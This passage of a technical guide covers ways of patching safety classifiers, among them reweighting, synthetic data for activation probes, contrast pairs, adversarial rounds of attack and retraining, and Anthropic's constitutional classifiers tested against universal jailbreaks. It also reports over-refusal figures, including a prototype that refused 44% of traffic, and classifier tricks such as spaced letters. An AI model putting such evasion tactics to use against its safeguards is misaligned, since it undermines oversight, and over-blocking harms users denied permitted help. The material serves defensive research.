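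Zhang and colleagues found that reweighting existing comments could sometimes replace adding new texts. They gave each comment a weight equal to the overall share of its label divided by that label's share among comments mentioning the same group. Ignoring length, a toxic comment containing "gay" would get a weight of 0.096/0.574 ≈ 0.17, and a non-toxic one 0.904/0.426 ≈ 2.1. On the Wikipedia data, reweighting cut the spread of false-positive rates to 4.8, compared with 5.3 for added texts, though AUROC on ordinary comments was slightly lower, at 0.956 compared with 0.959. The two methods also gave similar results on a dataset of 1.8 million comments.

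Reweighting takes little effort, but it adds no variety. Reweighting the texts that contain "all immigrants" so that hateful ones make up 10% of the total weight would make each of the four safe texts count almost five times, but the model would still have only four examples of harmless use to learn from.

Variety also mattered when Klu and Sethi (2023), two Google researchers, repeated the experiment with far more words. For *TIDE*, they compiled a lexicon of about 15,000 identity terms and used it to find non-toxic texts to add. Adding these texts made toxicity rates and the classifier's performance more equal across groups, but overall performance fell. They got better results by generating five altered copies of examples, each replacing the original identity term with a very different one. This gave the highest AUROC and the most equal results of the methods they compared, though the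 test again used template sentences.

### How much data each concept needs

When a kind of text is missing altogether, the formula has no counts to work with. Earlier research on activation probes, which read a language model's internal activations, had favoured breadth over depth, which means covering more kinds of text instead of writing more examples of each. A preprint of October 2026 tests how far this advice holds. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes to detect three things:

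- *High-stakes situations*, with four test sets: chatbot conversations, clinical documents, dialogues between doctors and patients, and requests to a software agent that can use tools.
- *Harmful replies*, meaning replies that could hurt a person, also with four test sets. They include advice on everyday dilemmas and answers to dangerous requests.
- *Instruction-following*, with six test sets, each built around one way of failing. In one the chatbot refuses a harmless request, for example, and in another it contradicts a document that the user supplied.

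The 14 test sets contain 6,462 conversations, half with each label. Four language models wrote the training data, using either a general prompt that defined the concept or a detailed prompt that also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of these synthetic examples, usually with eight random draws at each size. Most of the experiments used Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open model from Google. The table gives the AUROC of probes trained on data from the detailed prompts, averaged over the four language models that wrote the data.

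| Concept | 10 examples | 80 examples | 590 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Harmful | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Instruction-following | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The probes for high-stakes and harmful content were close to their best with 80 examples. Increasing the number from 80 to 590 improved the instruction probes by another 0.08 to 0.21, depending on the generator, and with two of the four generators they were still improving at 590.

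To compare the curves on one scale, Checkervarty fitted each with the formula

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k)),

where A(n) is the AUROC with n examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k sets how steeply it rises. At n = m the denominator is 2, so the probe has made exactly half of its total gain. Checkervarty calls m the half-gain size. Its median was 22 examples for high-stakes and for harmful content, and 164 for instruction-following.

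The number of examples needed to reach half the gain is useful for comparing concepts, but a developer would normally want more than half. On a curve with k = 1, reaching 90% of the gain takes nine times as many examples as reaching half.

The concept and the test set together explained 42 to 45% of the variation in half-gain size (on a logarithmic scale). The generator, the model the probe read and the level of detail in the prompt together explained less than 10%. The concepts also ranked in roughly the same order on three smaller models, although the smallest, with a billion parameters, could barely learn instruction-following.

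More examples did not make up for a poor description of what to write. With the general prompt, instruction probes reached an average AUROC of 0.71 at 590 examples, the same as with the detailed prompt at 80. With one generator's general-prompt data, AUROC rose to 0.78 at 80 examples, then fell to 0.71 at 590.

### Whether one kind of example covers another

Instruction-following needed more data than the other concepts, and it had six kinds of conversation while they had four. To test whether the extra kinds explained the difference, Checkervarty trained three probes for each test set: one on examples of that set's own kind, one on the whole mixture, and one on the mixture without that kind. The ratio R is the half-gain size for the whole mixture divided by the half-gain size for the set's own kind. If all kinds of examples are equally useful, R is 1. If only the set's own kind helps, R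 equals K, the number of kinds, because only one in K examples in the mixture is useful.

The table gives the medians for synthetic examples. "Gain kept" is the share of the mixture's improvement that remained after Checkervarty removed examples of the same kind as those in the test set.

| Concept | Kinds (K) | Half-gain size, own kind | Half-gain size, mixture | R | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
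| High-stakes | 4 | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 95% |
| Harmful | 4 | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 90% |
| Instruction-following | 6 | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 67% |

For every concept, a probe made half of its gain on a given kind of example after seeing about 7 to 11 of that kind. For high-stakes situations, a probe trained on the other three kinds could judge clinical documents well without having seen any. For instruction-following, a probe that had learned to spot needless refusals was much less useful for spotting answers that contradicted a document. Checkervarty attributes 79% of the gap in half-gain size between instruction-following and the other concepts to this lack of transfer, again on a logarithmic scale. With real examples instead of synthetic ones, the figure was 66% and the order of the concepts was the same.

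Synthetic data needs to cover every kind of example when training on one kind does not help with the others, as in instruction-following. For high-stakes situations, though, examples of one kind can replace most of the others.

Developers want to know which case they are in before generating hundreds of examples. Checkervarty tried 118 ways of predicting the half-gain size from properties of the test data, such as how cleanly the two labels separate in the model's activations. None predicted it better than knowing the concept alone.

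What did help was a transfer test on a small synthetic dataset in which every example has a label for its kind. The developer trains a probe on one kind, measures its AUROC on the others, and repeats this for each kind. The median of these scores is T. If T is 1, the kinds transfer perfectly and R should be 1. If T is 0.5, the probe is guessing on the other kinds and R should be K. A straight line between these two points gives

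R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

For instruction-following, K = 6 and T = 0.80, so R = 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.20 = 3. The measured value was 5.3, or 6.3 if one takes the median over test sets instead of over every pairing of generator and test set. The rule therefore underestimated the need by about half for this concept, which needed the most data. It did better with real examples, where T was 0.59 and the rule gave 5.1 against a measured 4.7. The rule may do worse with synthetic examples because a single generator writes all the kinds in a similar style, which makes transfer between them look easier than it is in real conversations.

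Suppose the newspaper wants a probe that distinguishes threats from harmless uses of violent words, and its developer lists four kinds of comment: sport, cooking, gardening and film. If T is 0.95, R is 1.3, and at 10 examples per kind, the probe should need about 13 examples in total to make half its gain. If T is 0.60, R is 3.4 and the total rises to about 34. The developer can use these totals to estimate how much more data the harder case needs, but not how much data is enough.

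The rule came within a factor of two of the measured R on 12 of the 14 test sets with real examples and on 8 of 13 with synthetic ones. It does not predict which kind within a concept needs the most examples. For one instruction test set, in which the chatbot repeats its answer to an earlier question, the rule gave 3.1, but the measured R was 32.

### Other ways to choose the examples

Checkervarty also compared the prompted data with examples from automated red-teaming. An attacking language model wrote conversations meant to fool the probe, and a second model judged the correct labels. The program kept the conversations the probe misclassified, added a minimally edited copy of each with the opposite label, and retrained the probe on the growing collection. It repeated this for ten rounds with each of four attackers, starting from 50 ordinary synthetic examples.

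When the attackers had a description of the test conversations, AUROC rose by 0.12 for instruction-following, by 0.05 for high-stakes situations and by less than 0.01 for harmful replies. No version reached a higher AUROC than the best set of prompted examples for its concept. For instruction-following, about 250 red-teaming examples did as well as 170 to 350 from the detailed prompt, so the added complexity of red-teaming had no benefit there. But these probes were new and general, and red-teaming may be more useful for finding a particular blind spot in a classifier that already works well.

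Several simpler strategies had mixed results:

- *One prompt for each kind.* A short prompt about a single kind of conversation cut the median half-gain size for instruction-following from about 100 to 38. It came within 0.03 of the detailed prompt's AUROC on eight test sets, but it did much worse where the short description left out an important feature.
- *Prompts written by a language model.* Claude Opus 5 read real conversations from six test sets and wrote five prompts for each. The choice of prompt changed the final AUROC by up to 0.23, while prompts that stayed close to the test conversations had nearly the same half-gain size. The model had seen the test data, so a developer should not expect the same scores on unseen traffic.
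- *Mixing generators.* Combining the general-prompt data of all four generators helped for high-stakes situations and made little difference for harmful replies. For instruction-following, the mixture did worse than the best single generator on four of the six test sets.
- *Filtering.* Removing the examples that a simple word-count classifier found easiest had no measurable effect, and neither did rebalancing the lengths and formats of the conversations.

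The best generator also depended on the number of examples. For instruction-following, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the best probe with 590 examples, but with 80 it was 0.08 behind Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

### From probes to fine-tuned classifiers

The preprint is by one independent researcher and covers three concepts, which is few for a general claim about what determines how much data is needed. Many of the fitted half-gain sizes are also imprecise, with 95% intervals spanning more than a factor of ten for a third of the curves that rose at all. Although the training examples were synthetic, Checkervarty decided when to stop training using real, labelled conversations from the same sources as the test sets. A developer without such data might get worse results from the same number of examples.

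The absolute numbers apply only to probes. A probe has few parameters to adjust because the language model has already turned the text into useful internal features, so it can learn from tens or hundreds of examples. Fine-tuning adjusts far more parameters and usually takes far more data. For example, OpenAI added 69,000 curated synthetic examples to the training data for its moderation classifier, though that figure is not a measured minimum.

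The transfer test should carry over better than the counts. A developer patching the "all immigrants" error in a fine-tuned classifier could first add only neutral statements, retrain, and check whether the classifier still flags news reports that quote an insult. If it does, the patch needs examples of both kinds. The developer can then add them in stages, perhaps to running totals of 13, 50 and 149, and stop when scores on fresh texts of each kind no longer improve.

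## Examples written by people

People can produce the missing examples by filling slots in sentence templates, editing existing texts just enough to change the correct label, or writing texts to fool the classifier and adding the ones that succeed to the training data. The main experiments described here date from 2019 to 2022 and used classifiers that are small by current standards. Researchers have since used language models for some of these tasks, including the attacks and minimal edits in Checkervarty's red-teaming experiments.

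### Templates with a slot

After OpenAI's classifier flagged "black women." as hateful, Markov and colleagues at the company wrote templates, such as "[subject] is selfish", whose wording tended to produce hateful predictions. They filled the slot with either a demographic group, such as Latinos, which makes the sentence hateful, or a random object, such as "black blanket", which makes it safe.

The same insult then appears with both labels, so it no longer predicts hate by itself. Markov and colleagues believe the improvement came from this contrast. The classifier has to learn that neither an insult nor the name of a group is enough to make a text hateful, but the two together may be.

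A classifier might add 0.4 to a text's score for an insult and 0.4 for the name of a group, with a threshold of 0.7. It would flag "Latinos are selfish" at 0.8 and pass texts that contain only an insult or only a group name. But if it treats "black" as the name of a group, it would also flag "The black blanket is selfish" at 0.8. To get that sentence right, it has to take account of what "black" describes. The choice of objects matters because a sentence about a wooden chair would not teach the classifier to do this.

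A full set of contrasts has four kinds of sentence:

| | With an insult | Without an insult |
|---|---|---|
| About a group | "Latinos are selfish" (hateful) | "Latinos are voting today" (safe) |
| About an object | "The black blanket is selfish" (safe) | "The black blanket is warm" (safe) |

The template above covers only the left-hand column, where naming a group always makes the sentence hateful. A patch built from that column alone could strengthen the classifier's link between group names and hate. Adding safe sentences about groups prevents this, and a writer can make them by replacing the insult with a neutral description.

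A classifier trained on about 90,000 public texts reached an AUPRC of 0.417 for hate on a sample of OpenAI's real traffic. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised this to 0.551, averaged over three training runs. Most other categories also improved, but one got worse.

This is a large gain, but it is hard to say how much of it came from the contrast between groups and objects, because Markov and colleagues report no control model like the one that Dixon and colleagues trained. The gain also disappeared when the team changed the training method, using unlabelled production texts to make the model represent public and production texts alike. With that method, AUPRC for hate was 0.491 without the synthetic examples and 0.476 with them. Some of the bias did remain, but AUPRC doesn't measure how many harmless mentions of groups the classifier still flags, because it covers every kind of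 hateful and safe text.

Templates also lack variety. A template filled with forty groups and fifty insults gives 2,000 sentences, all with the same grammar. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) describes a hate-speech project whose annotators often wrote sentences that differed only in the group they named. A simple rule could classify these sentences, so the model learned little from them, and the project banned templates.

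Examples written by people can also be skewed. The 21 training texts that led to OpenAI's "all immigrants" error came from HateCheck, a set of 3,728 test sentences for hate classifiers, 69% of which are hateful.

### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two texts with similar topics and wording but different correct labels. A writer makes one by changing an existing text just enough to change its correct label. The newspaper's moderators could turn the harmless boxing comment "He'll knock him out on Saturday" into the threat "I'll knock you out on Saturday". Both contain "knock", "out" and "Saturday", so the classifier has to use the pronouns to tell them apart.

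The best-known experiment, reported in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), used film reviews. The researchers hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to make positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive. They told the workers to make the text fit its new label, keep it coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One review described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave the film 3 stars out of 10. The worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8. The researchers inspected every revision and rejected about 2%, because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam.

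Contrast pairs can correct shortcuts that nobody has noticed. In the original reviews, the word "horror" was a sign of a negative opinion. Suppose 40 reviews contain it and 30 of those are negative. If workers reverse the opinion in all 40 but keep the word "horror", the combined data contain 40 negative and 40 positive reviews with the word, so it no longer predicts the opinion. The same happens to every other word that the workers leave unchanged.

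Kaushik and colleagues compared two training sets of 3,400 reviews each. One contained only original reviews, and the other contained equal numbers of original reviews and revised versions of them. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of BERT and a support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that gives each word a weight. The last three columns show accuracy on texts from other sources.

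| Classifier and training data | Original reviews | Revised reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, originals only | 85.1 | 54.3 | 74.7 | 61.2 | 81.8 |
| SVM, with revisions | 83.7 | 87.3 | 77.1 | 66.5 | 87.6 |
| BERT, originals only | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |
| BERT, with revisions | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 89.4 |

The SVM trained only on the original reviews did little better than guessing on the revised ones. Adding the revisions to the training data fixed this and lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by less than two points. It also improved accuracy on the other sources in 14 of 15 comparisons across five types of classifier. This is better evidence than the result on the revised reviews, because the people who wrote the texts in the other sources had no part in the editing.

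The results were less favourable on a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT scored 73.5% on the ordinary test when its training data included edited examples, and 77.8% when it was trained on the same number of original examples. Including edited examples made it much better on the edited test sentences, but a developer whose traffic looks like the ordinary test would have lost about four percentage points.

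There are several reasons why contrast pairs may not help on new data:

- *Each edit shows one way to change the label.* Two workers who edited the same review overlapped in only about a quarter of the places they changed. For the longest reviews, the overlap was 16%. The classifier sees one writer's solution and may learn little about the others.
- *Edited texts have their own regularities.* An SVM trained only on revised reviews scored 91.2% on other revised reviews but 58.3% on originals. BERT could also tell revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time.
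- *A few pairs can get lost in a large dataset.* When Kaushik and colleagues added 1,700 revised reviews to 19,000 originals, BERT still scored 93.9% on revised reviews, but the SVM managed only 76.2% and naive Bayes 48.4%.
- *Small edits tend to be simple.* Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, used a language model to make larger changes while keeping some resemblance to the original. In some settings, their examples improved sentiment classifiers more than hand-edited pairs did.

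In the film reviews, a word that appeared equally often in positive and negative reviews was neutral because half of the reviews were positive. The training data of a safety classifier usually contain far more safe texts than forbidden ones, so the developer may need to add more safe texts along with the pairs.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) used the same kind of editing to make tests instead of training data. Researchers who knew each dataset well edited examples from ten test sets. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions, while people scored about 94% on both. Gardner and colleagues kept such edits out of the training data because a model might learn simple rules from them that work only on similar edits. They also advise writers not to look at a model's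 output while editing, because the examples would then reflect that model's quirks.

### Rounds of attack and retraining

A developer patching a particular classifier may want examples of the errors that classifier makes. To find them, people write texts, see the classifier's verdicts and keep trying until it makes a mistake. The developer trains a new version on what they found, and the writers then look for errors in that version.

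In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues at Facebook applied this method to offensive chat messages. Vidgen and colleagues combined it with contrast pairs to improve hate detection. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on a classifier that filters out story continuations in which someone gets hurt.

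| Project | Rounds | Texts collected | First classifier | Last classifier attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinan and colleagues | 3 | 3,000 | 74% of messages got past it | 18% |
| Vidgen and colleagues | 4 | 41,255 | wrong on 54.7% of entries | 27.7% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 3 | 18,910 for training | 20 minutes to find a failure | 44 minutes |

The counts for Dinan and colleagues leave out a later experiment with whole conversations, and the times for Ziegler and colleagues come from people who worked without a special tool.

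*Offensive messages.* Dinan and colleagues asked crowd workers for messages that would not be "ok" in a friendly conversation with a stranger but that the classifier would let through. Workers could score up to five points and had two attempts at each, so they could learn from a failure. The researchers retrained the classifier after every 1,000 successes.

They also collected 3,000 ordinary offensive messages from workers who weren't trying to fool a classifier. About 18% of these contained profanity, compared with under 3% of the attacks in each round. In samples of 100 from the first round, 19 attacks used figurative language, compared with 11 ordinary messages, and 14 attacks required knowledge of the world, compared with 8 ordinary messages. A remark about "snakes hiding in the grass", for instance, is offensive without containing an offensive word.

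Training on attacks made the classifier better at detecting new attacks but worse at detecting ordinary offensive messages. The researchers measured performance with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, in per cent. On new attacks, the classifier trained on all three rounds of attacks scored 67.6, and the one trained on ordinary messages scored 41.8. On ordinary offensive messages, they scored 83.7 and 88.0 respectively.

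It also made the classifier too strict. On the Wikipedia comments that the first version had learned from, recall rose from 82% to 86%, but precision fell from 85% to 71%. This probably happened because workers looked only for offensive messages that the classifier missed. The acceptable messages in the new data came from friendly small talk, so they did little to teach the classifier that a hostile-looking message can be harmless.

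Resistance to attacks in single messages did not protect the retrained classifier against attacks in conversations. When workers could reply to a conversation, 77% of their messages got past it. For example, "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless alone but cruel as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?" The researchers collected 3,000 such replies and found that a classifier that could read the preceding conversation detected them better.

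*Hateful and acceptable texts together.* Vidgen and colleagues had their annotators look for false alarms as well as misses. The first classifier had learned from 468,928 texts in eleven public datasets, yet it misclassified more than half of what the annotators wrote. Each round had different instructions:

1. Annotators invented their own ways to fool the classifier.
2. They worked from a list of known tricks, such as spaces between letters, rhetorical questions and, among acceptable texts, insults aimed at objects.
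3. They based their texts on real hateful posts, with substantial changes.
4. They each concentrated on one group and also looked for difficult acceptable texts about it.

From the second round on, annotators created half of the entries by editing the other half so that the correct label flipped. They might replace a group with "the local council" or add "not" to an accusation.

The error rate hardly changed between the last two rounds, but the classifier may still have improved, because the annotators had become more skilled. Fixed tests are more informative. On the fourth round's test set, F1 averaged over the two labels rose from 61 for the first classifier to 76 for the last. On HateCheck, accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, but this may overstate the improvement, because the tricks in the second round resemble the weaknesses that HateCheck tests, and 21 entries matched its sentences except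 for capitals and punctuation.

The HateCheck results also suggest that one-sided data can make a classifier worse at recognizing acceptable text. In the first round, 65% of the entries annotators wrote were hateful and 35% were acceptable. After training on them, the second classifier was right about only 67% of HateCheck's acceptable sentences, fewer than the first classifier. Later rounds had equal numbers of both labels, and the last classifier reached 93%. Other things also changed between rounds, but together with the loss of precision in the Facebook experiment, these results are a good reason to collect false alarms from the start.

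Ziegler and colleagues wanted a classifier that almost never fails to detect injuries in stories. They started with 166,210 labelled snippets, each a short passage of fan fiction with a possible next sentence. Contractors first wrote snippets to fool the classifier without any tools, which produced 1,492 training examples. A language model paraphrased the snippets that succeeded to make another 12,514. Contractors then wrote 4,904 more with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score.

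Contractors using the tool needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the first classifier and 26 minutes in the last. Without it, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. The attacks that fooled the last classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so these weaknesses had mostly been there from the beginning. The failures also became milder. Of ten failures found for each version, the worst for the first classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst for the last only implied that a character's father had died.

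On ordinary snippets, both versions missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. With so few misses, the test was too small to detect an improvement. The researchers had also set the threshold at about 0.002, which rejected roughly a quarter of the harmless continuations. A story generator can replace a rejected continuation by writing another, but a newspaper that held a quarter of its harmless comments would be over-blocking.

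The longer search times are good evidence that the contractors' tactics had become less effective, but weaker evidence that other attackers' tactics had too. Researchers on the team used the same tool with different tactics and still found failures that involved direct injury.

### How instructions and pay shape the examples

Writers respond to what a project rewards. In Vidgen and colleagues' project, annotators used templates partly because templates raised the classifier's error rate, and the list of tricks led some of them to write unrealistic texts. New guidance stressed realism, and when annotators then drew on real posts, the share of hateful entries that expressed hostility indirectly rose from 15% to 24%. It reached 29% in the fourth round.

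Writers can also turn to doubtful cases as the classifier improves. Ziegler and colleagues' contractors tended to do this, submitting ambiguous injuries, which counted as much as obvious ones. Vidgen and colleagues measured agreement between annotators using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth. Some apparent failures in late rounds may therefore be disagreements about the policy, so another person should check them before they enter the training data.

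When a small team writes the examples, the data reflects the team's own style. Vidgen and colleagues found that their classifier performed substantially worse on texts by annotators whose work was not in the training data. From then on, they reserved some writers for the test sets, and these writers supplied about half of the test entries. To get more variety from each writer, Dinan and colleagues suggested a topic, such as bowling or Gouda cheese, for half of the single messages.

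The time per example varies widely:

| Task | Minutes per example | Hours per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert edit, most datasets (Gardner and colleagues) | 1–3 | 17–50 |
| Edit of a film review by a crowd worker (Kaushik and colleagues) | 5 | 83 |
| Failure of the first story classifier, with the tool (Ziegler and colleagues) | 13 | 217 |
| Failure of the last story classifier, with the tool | 26 | 433 |
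| Failure of the last story classifier, without the tool | 44 | 733 |

The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the last three rows show that attacks take more effort as the classifier improves. The work also becomes more tiresome, and contractors told Ziegler and colleagues that it was significantly more frustrating without the tool.

Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 per revised text, or about $7.80 an hour at five minutes each, and their whole study cost $10,778. A fixed price per text gives workers a reason to make the quickest edit that will pass review, so the edits need careful checking. Dinan and colleagues awarded points that had no effect on pay, and gave bonuses for good effort. Vidgen and colleagues paid £16 an hour, including training and meetings, which removes the incentive to rush but costs more per text if people work slowly.

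Writing hateful text is also unpleasant and possibly harmful work. Annotators in that project visited hateful forums to find material, and 55% of them had been targets of online abuse. The project gave them training, supervision and daily meetings. It employed only twenty people over four months, partly because it could not have looked after a larger group properly. The small group limited the range of styles and experience in the data.

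## Examples generated by language models

A language model can write training texts much faster than people can, and it spares annotators some of the work of composing abuse. But its texts tend to be similar, many models refuse to write harmful ones, and a text does not always fit the label the developer asked for. Methods for dealing with these problems range from a one-sentence prompt containing a few random words to a long policy that a program turns into over a million examples.

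### Prompts with random ingredients

A zero-shot prompt describes the text the developer wants without showing an example. OpenAI used such prompts for self-harm, a category for which it initially had very few real texts. Markov and colleagues wrote a template with slots for the narrator, the time when the text takes place, the type of text, and a word it must contain. A program filled each slot at random.

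Suppose the newspaper has too few threats in its training data. Its developer could send a model the prompt "Write a comment that threatens another reader" a thousand times, but the model would mostly produce the most typical threats. If half the threats come from sports rivals, 30% from angry neighbours and 20% from political opponents, the chance that two threats have the same kind of author is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. If a program instead picks the kind of author for each prompt at random from a list of twenty, the chance is 1 in 20, or 0.05.

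Combining entries from several short lists produces a very large number of prompts. With 20 authors, 12 times, 10 types of text and 500 required words, a developer writes 542 entries and gets 1.2 million different prompts. The required word is especially useful because a model that has to fit "piano" into a threat must invent a situation it would rarely choose otherwise.

The acceptable texts need to mention the same things as the threats. If only the threats mention pianos and landlords, the added data can give the classifier a new shortcut, treating those words as signs of a threat.

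Random ingredients also vary only the features the developer thought to list. If the list varies who writes a threat but not how explicit it is, the generated threats may all be explicit, and a classifier trained on them could miss a veiled one. Markov and colleagues did not publish a comparison of prompts with and without random ingredients, so the argument for using them relies more on reasoning than on measurement.

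### Prompts that include real examples

A few-shot prompt shows the model some examples and asks for more like them. OpenAI used this method for subcategories that were still rare after it searched its traffic for examples. Real examples contain details that nobody would think to ask for, such as how people spell and where they break off a sentence.

A model shown real examples may copy them too closely. A developer with 12 real examples can show the model three at a time in 220 different combinations, which helps, but all the new texts derive from the same 12. If nine of those came from one forum, most of the output will probably sound like that forum. OpenAI's staff inspected the generated texts by hand to avoid amplifying biases of this kind.

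In *GRAID*, Rad, Purpura and colleagues at the bank Capital One (2025) measured what a more controlled version of this approach adds. They started with 600 harmful texts in each of four classes (illegal activities, violence, insults and controversial topics) and expanded this collection in two stages.

In the first stage, a fine-tuned language model receives the name of the class and the sum of the vectors that represent the words in one existing text. The model tries to reconstruct that text. Because the sum does not record word order, the model usually writes a similar text instead of the original.

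In the second stage, a different model rewrites texts more freely. A program then checks that each rewrite is different enough from its source. Another language model checks that the rewrite still belongs to the same class and follows at least one of the rewriting instructions. If a rewrite fails, the checking model explains why and the rewriting model tries again.

The table shows the F1 scores, averaged over the four classes, of two classifiers on two public datasets. For the last column, the classifiers were trained on sets of the same size as for the previous column, but with a random sample of the second stage's raw output, including texts that failed the checks.

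| Dataset and classifier | Original texts | First stage added | Both stages added | Both stages, second unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, ModernBERT | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| BeaverTails, RoBERTa | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| WildGuard, ModernBERT | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| WildGuard, RoBERTa | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The checks raised scores by between 0.01 and 0.05. In three of the four rows, adding unchecked rewrites did not improve the classifier. The comparison between checked and unchecked rewrites is fair because the amount of data is the same. The comparison between the first three columns is weaker because each training set is larger than the one before. There was no control that replaced the first stage with an equal number of plain paraphrases.

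The averages also combine very different results for individual classes. On WildGuard, RoBERTa's F1 for illegal activities rose from 0.39 to 0.81 with both stages, while ModernBERT's F1 for controversial topics fell from 0.76 to 0.70.

All four classes are kinds of harm, and every new text keeps the label of its source. The experiment therefore tests how well a classifier tells harms apart and provides little evidence about over-blocking. A developer who used the method on forbidden texts alone could make over-blocking worse. On BeaverTails, the average sentence grew from about 14 to 26 words in the accepted rewrites. If long sentences appeared mostly in forbidden training texts, a classifier might learn to flag texts because their sentences are long.

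Rad and colleagues also ran into refusals. In early experiments, safety-trained models such as Llama 3 were less effective at writing malicious texts, so they chose Mixtral, an older open model, as the generator for the second stage.

### Generating data from a written policy

A constitution is a written list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content from which a developer generates training examples. Anthropic introduced this method for safety classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025). The researchers wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get a chatbot to answer almost any harmful question in a field. They added two classifiers to the chatbot Claude. One checks what the user writes, and the other scores the answer as Claude produces it and can stop it partway through.

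The training data for both classifiers come from the same process:

1. *Write two lists.* In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring, producing and dispersing certain controlled chemicals. The permitted list includes school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of baking.
2. *Generate questions and answers.* A language model that Anthropic trained to be helpful, without training it to refuse, writes questions that cover the entries on both lists. It then writes harmful and harmless answers.
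3. *Remove refusals.* Even this model sometimes declines or wanders off topic. A refusal filed as a harmful answer would have the wrong label, so another model looks for refusals and discards them.
4. *Reword and translate.* A program produces further versions of each text by paraphrasing it, translating it or adding known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. The meaning stays the same, so the label does too.
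5. *Red-team automatically.* A language model reads descriptions of known attack methods and invents new attacks, which join the training data.
6. *Add ordinary harmless text.* The developers mix in pools of harmless questions and answers, which they collected from contractors and not from Claude's users.

The permitted list contains some surprising entries, such as making counterfeit money and planning a school shooting, because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons content. Other safeguards deal with other crimes. Without these entries, the classifier might learn to flag anything sinister, since most of the sinister texts in its training data would be about chemical weapons.

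Generated examples are attractive for patching mainly because a developer can correct the classifier by editing the policy. The developer has to name the missing kind of text but does not have to write examples of it. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues looked for harmless subjects that one version of the classifier blocked, added them to the permitted list, generated new examples and retrained the classifier, after which false positives fell.

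### From 44% refusals to 0.38 points

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could get past it. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports they submitted had answers to all ten, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. Its developers had deliberately favoured security when they designed it and set its thresholds. A classifier this strict would be unusable in practice, and refusing so much may explain some of its resistance to attack.

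For the next version, Sharma and colleagues wrote a much longer permitted list, added more training data and more kinds of rewording, and reset the thresholds. They also built the classifiers from a smaller model to save computation. They tested this version on attacks with disguises that were not in its training data. Claude refused 14% of these attacks without the classifiers and over 95% with them.

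The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 real conversations. That increase in refusals is only about 19 conversations, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it is clearly far below 44%. Prompting a larger model to do the classifiers' job, with or without examples in the prompt, stopped fewer attacks, refused more real conversations and needed more computation.

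The two versions are not directly comparable because the second covered only chemical weapons. When the developers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader policy, the false-positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%. This system also let through fewer attacks than the prototype in a sample from the red-teaming programme, but the participants had designed those attacks to beat the prototype. Too much changed between the versions to attribute the drop in refusals to the longer permitted list alone.

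An average over all traffic also understates the effect on the people most affected. In a sample of 1,000 chemistry conversations, Claude refused 3.6% of the requests and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. On two sets of harmless exam-style chemistry questions, the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the easier set and 26% of the harder one. A working chemist would therefore notice the classifiers much more than the typical user would. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors at the same resistance to attack, which suggests that the smaller ones were not capable enough at chemistry.

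### Which parts of the recipe matter

Sharma and colleagues ran an ablation to measure the effect of the permitted list. They trained classifiers without the examples generated from it but kept the ordinary pool of harmless text. Including the generated examples improved robustness to attacks by over 40%.

Harmless texts can help a classifier catch harmful ones because developers often set the threshold by deciding how many false positives they can accept. Suppose the newspaper accepts a false-positive rate of 2%, but its classifier gives many harmless comments about boxing a score of 0.85. The threshold then has to be higher than that, perhaps 0.9, and the classifier catches only half of the forbidden comments. If new harmless training examples bring those comments' scores down, the newspaper can lower the threshold to 0.7 and catch 80%.

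In another experiment, the developers removed one part of the permitted list at a time: harmless chemistry, harmful subjects other than chemistry, or everyday subjects such as film reviews. Each removal made the classifiers worse, especially the one that classifies answers. The most important part differed between the two classifiers. A patch may therefore need harmless examples both close to the blind spot and far from it.

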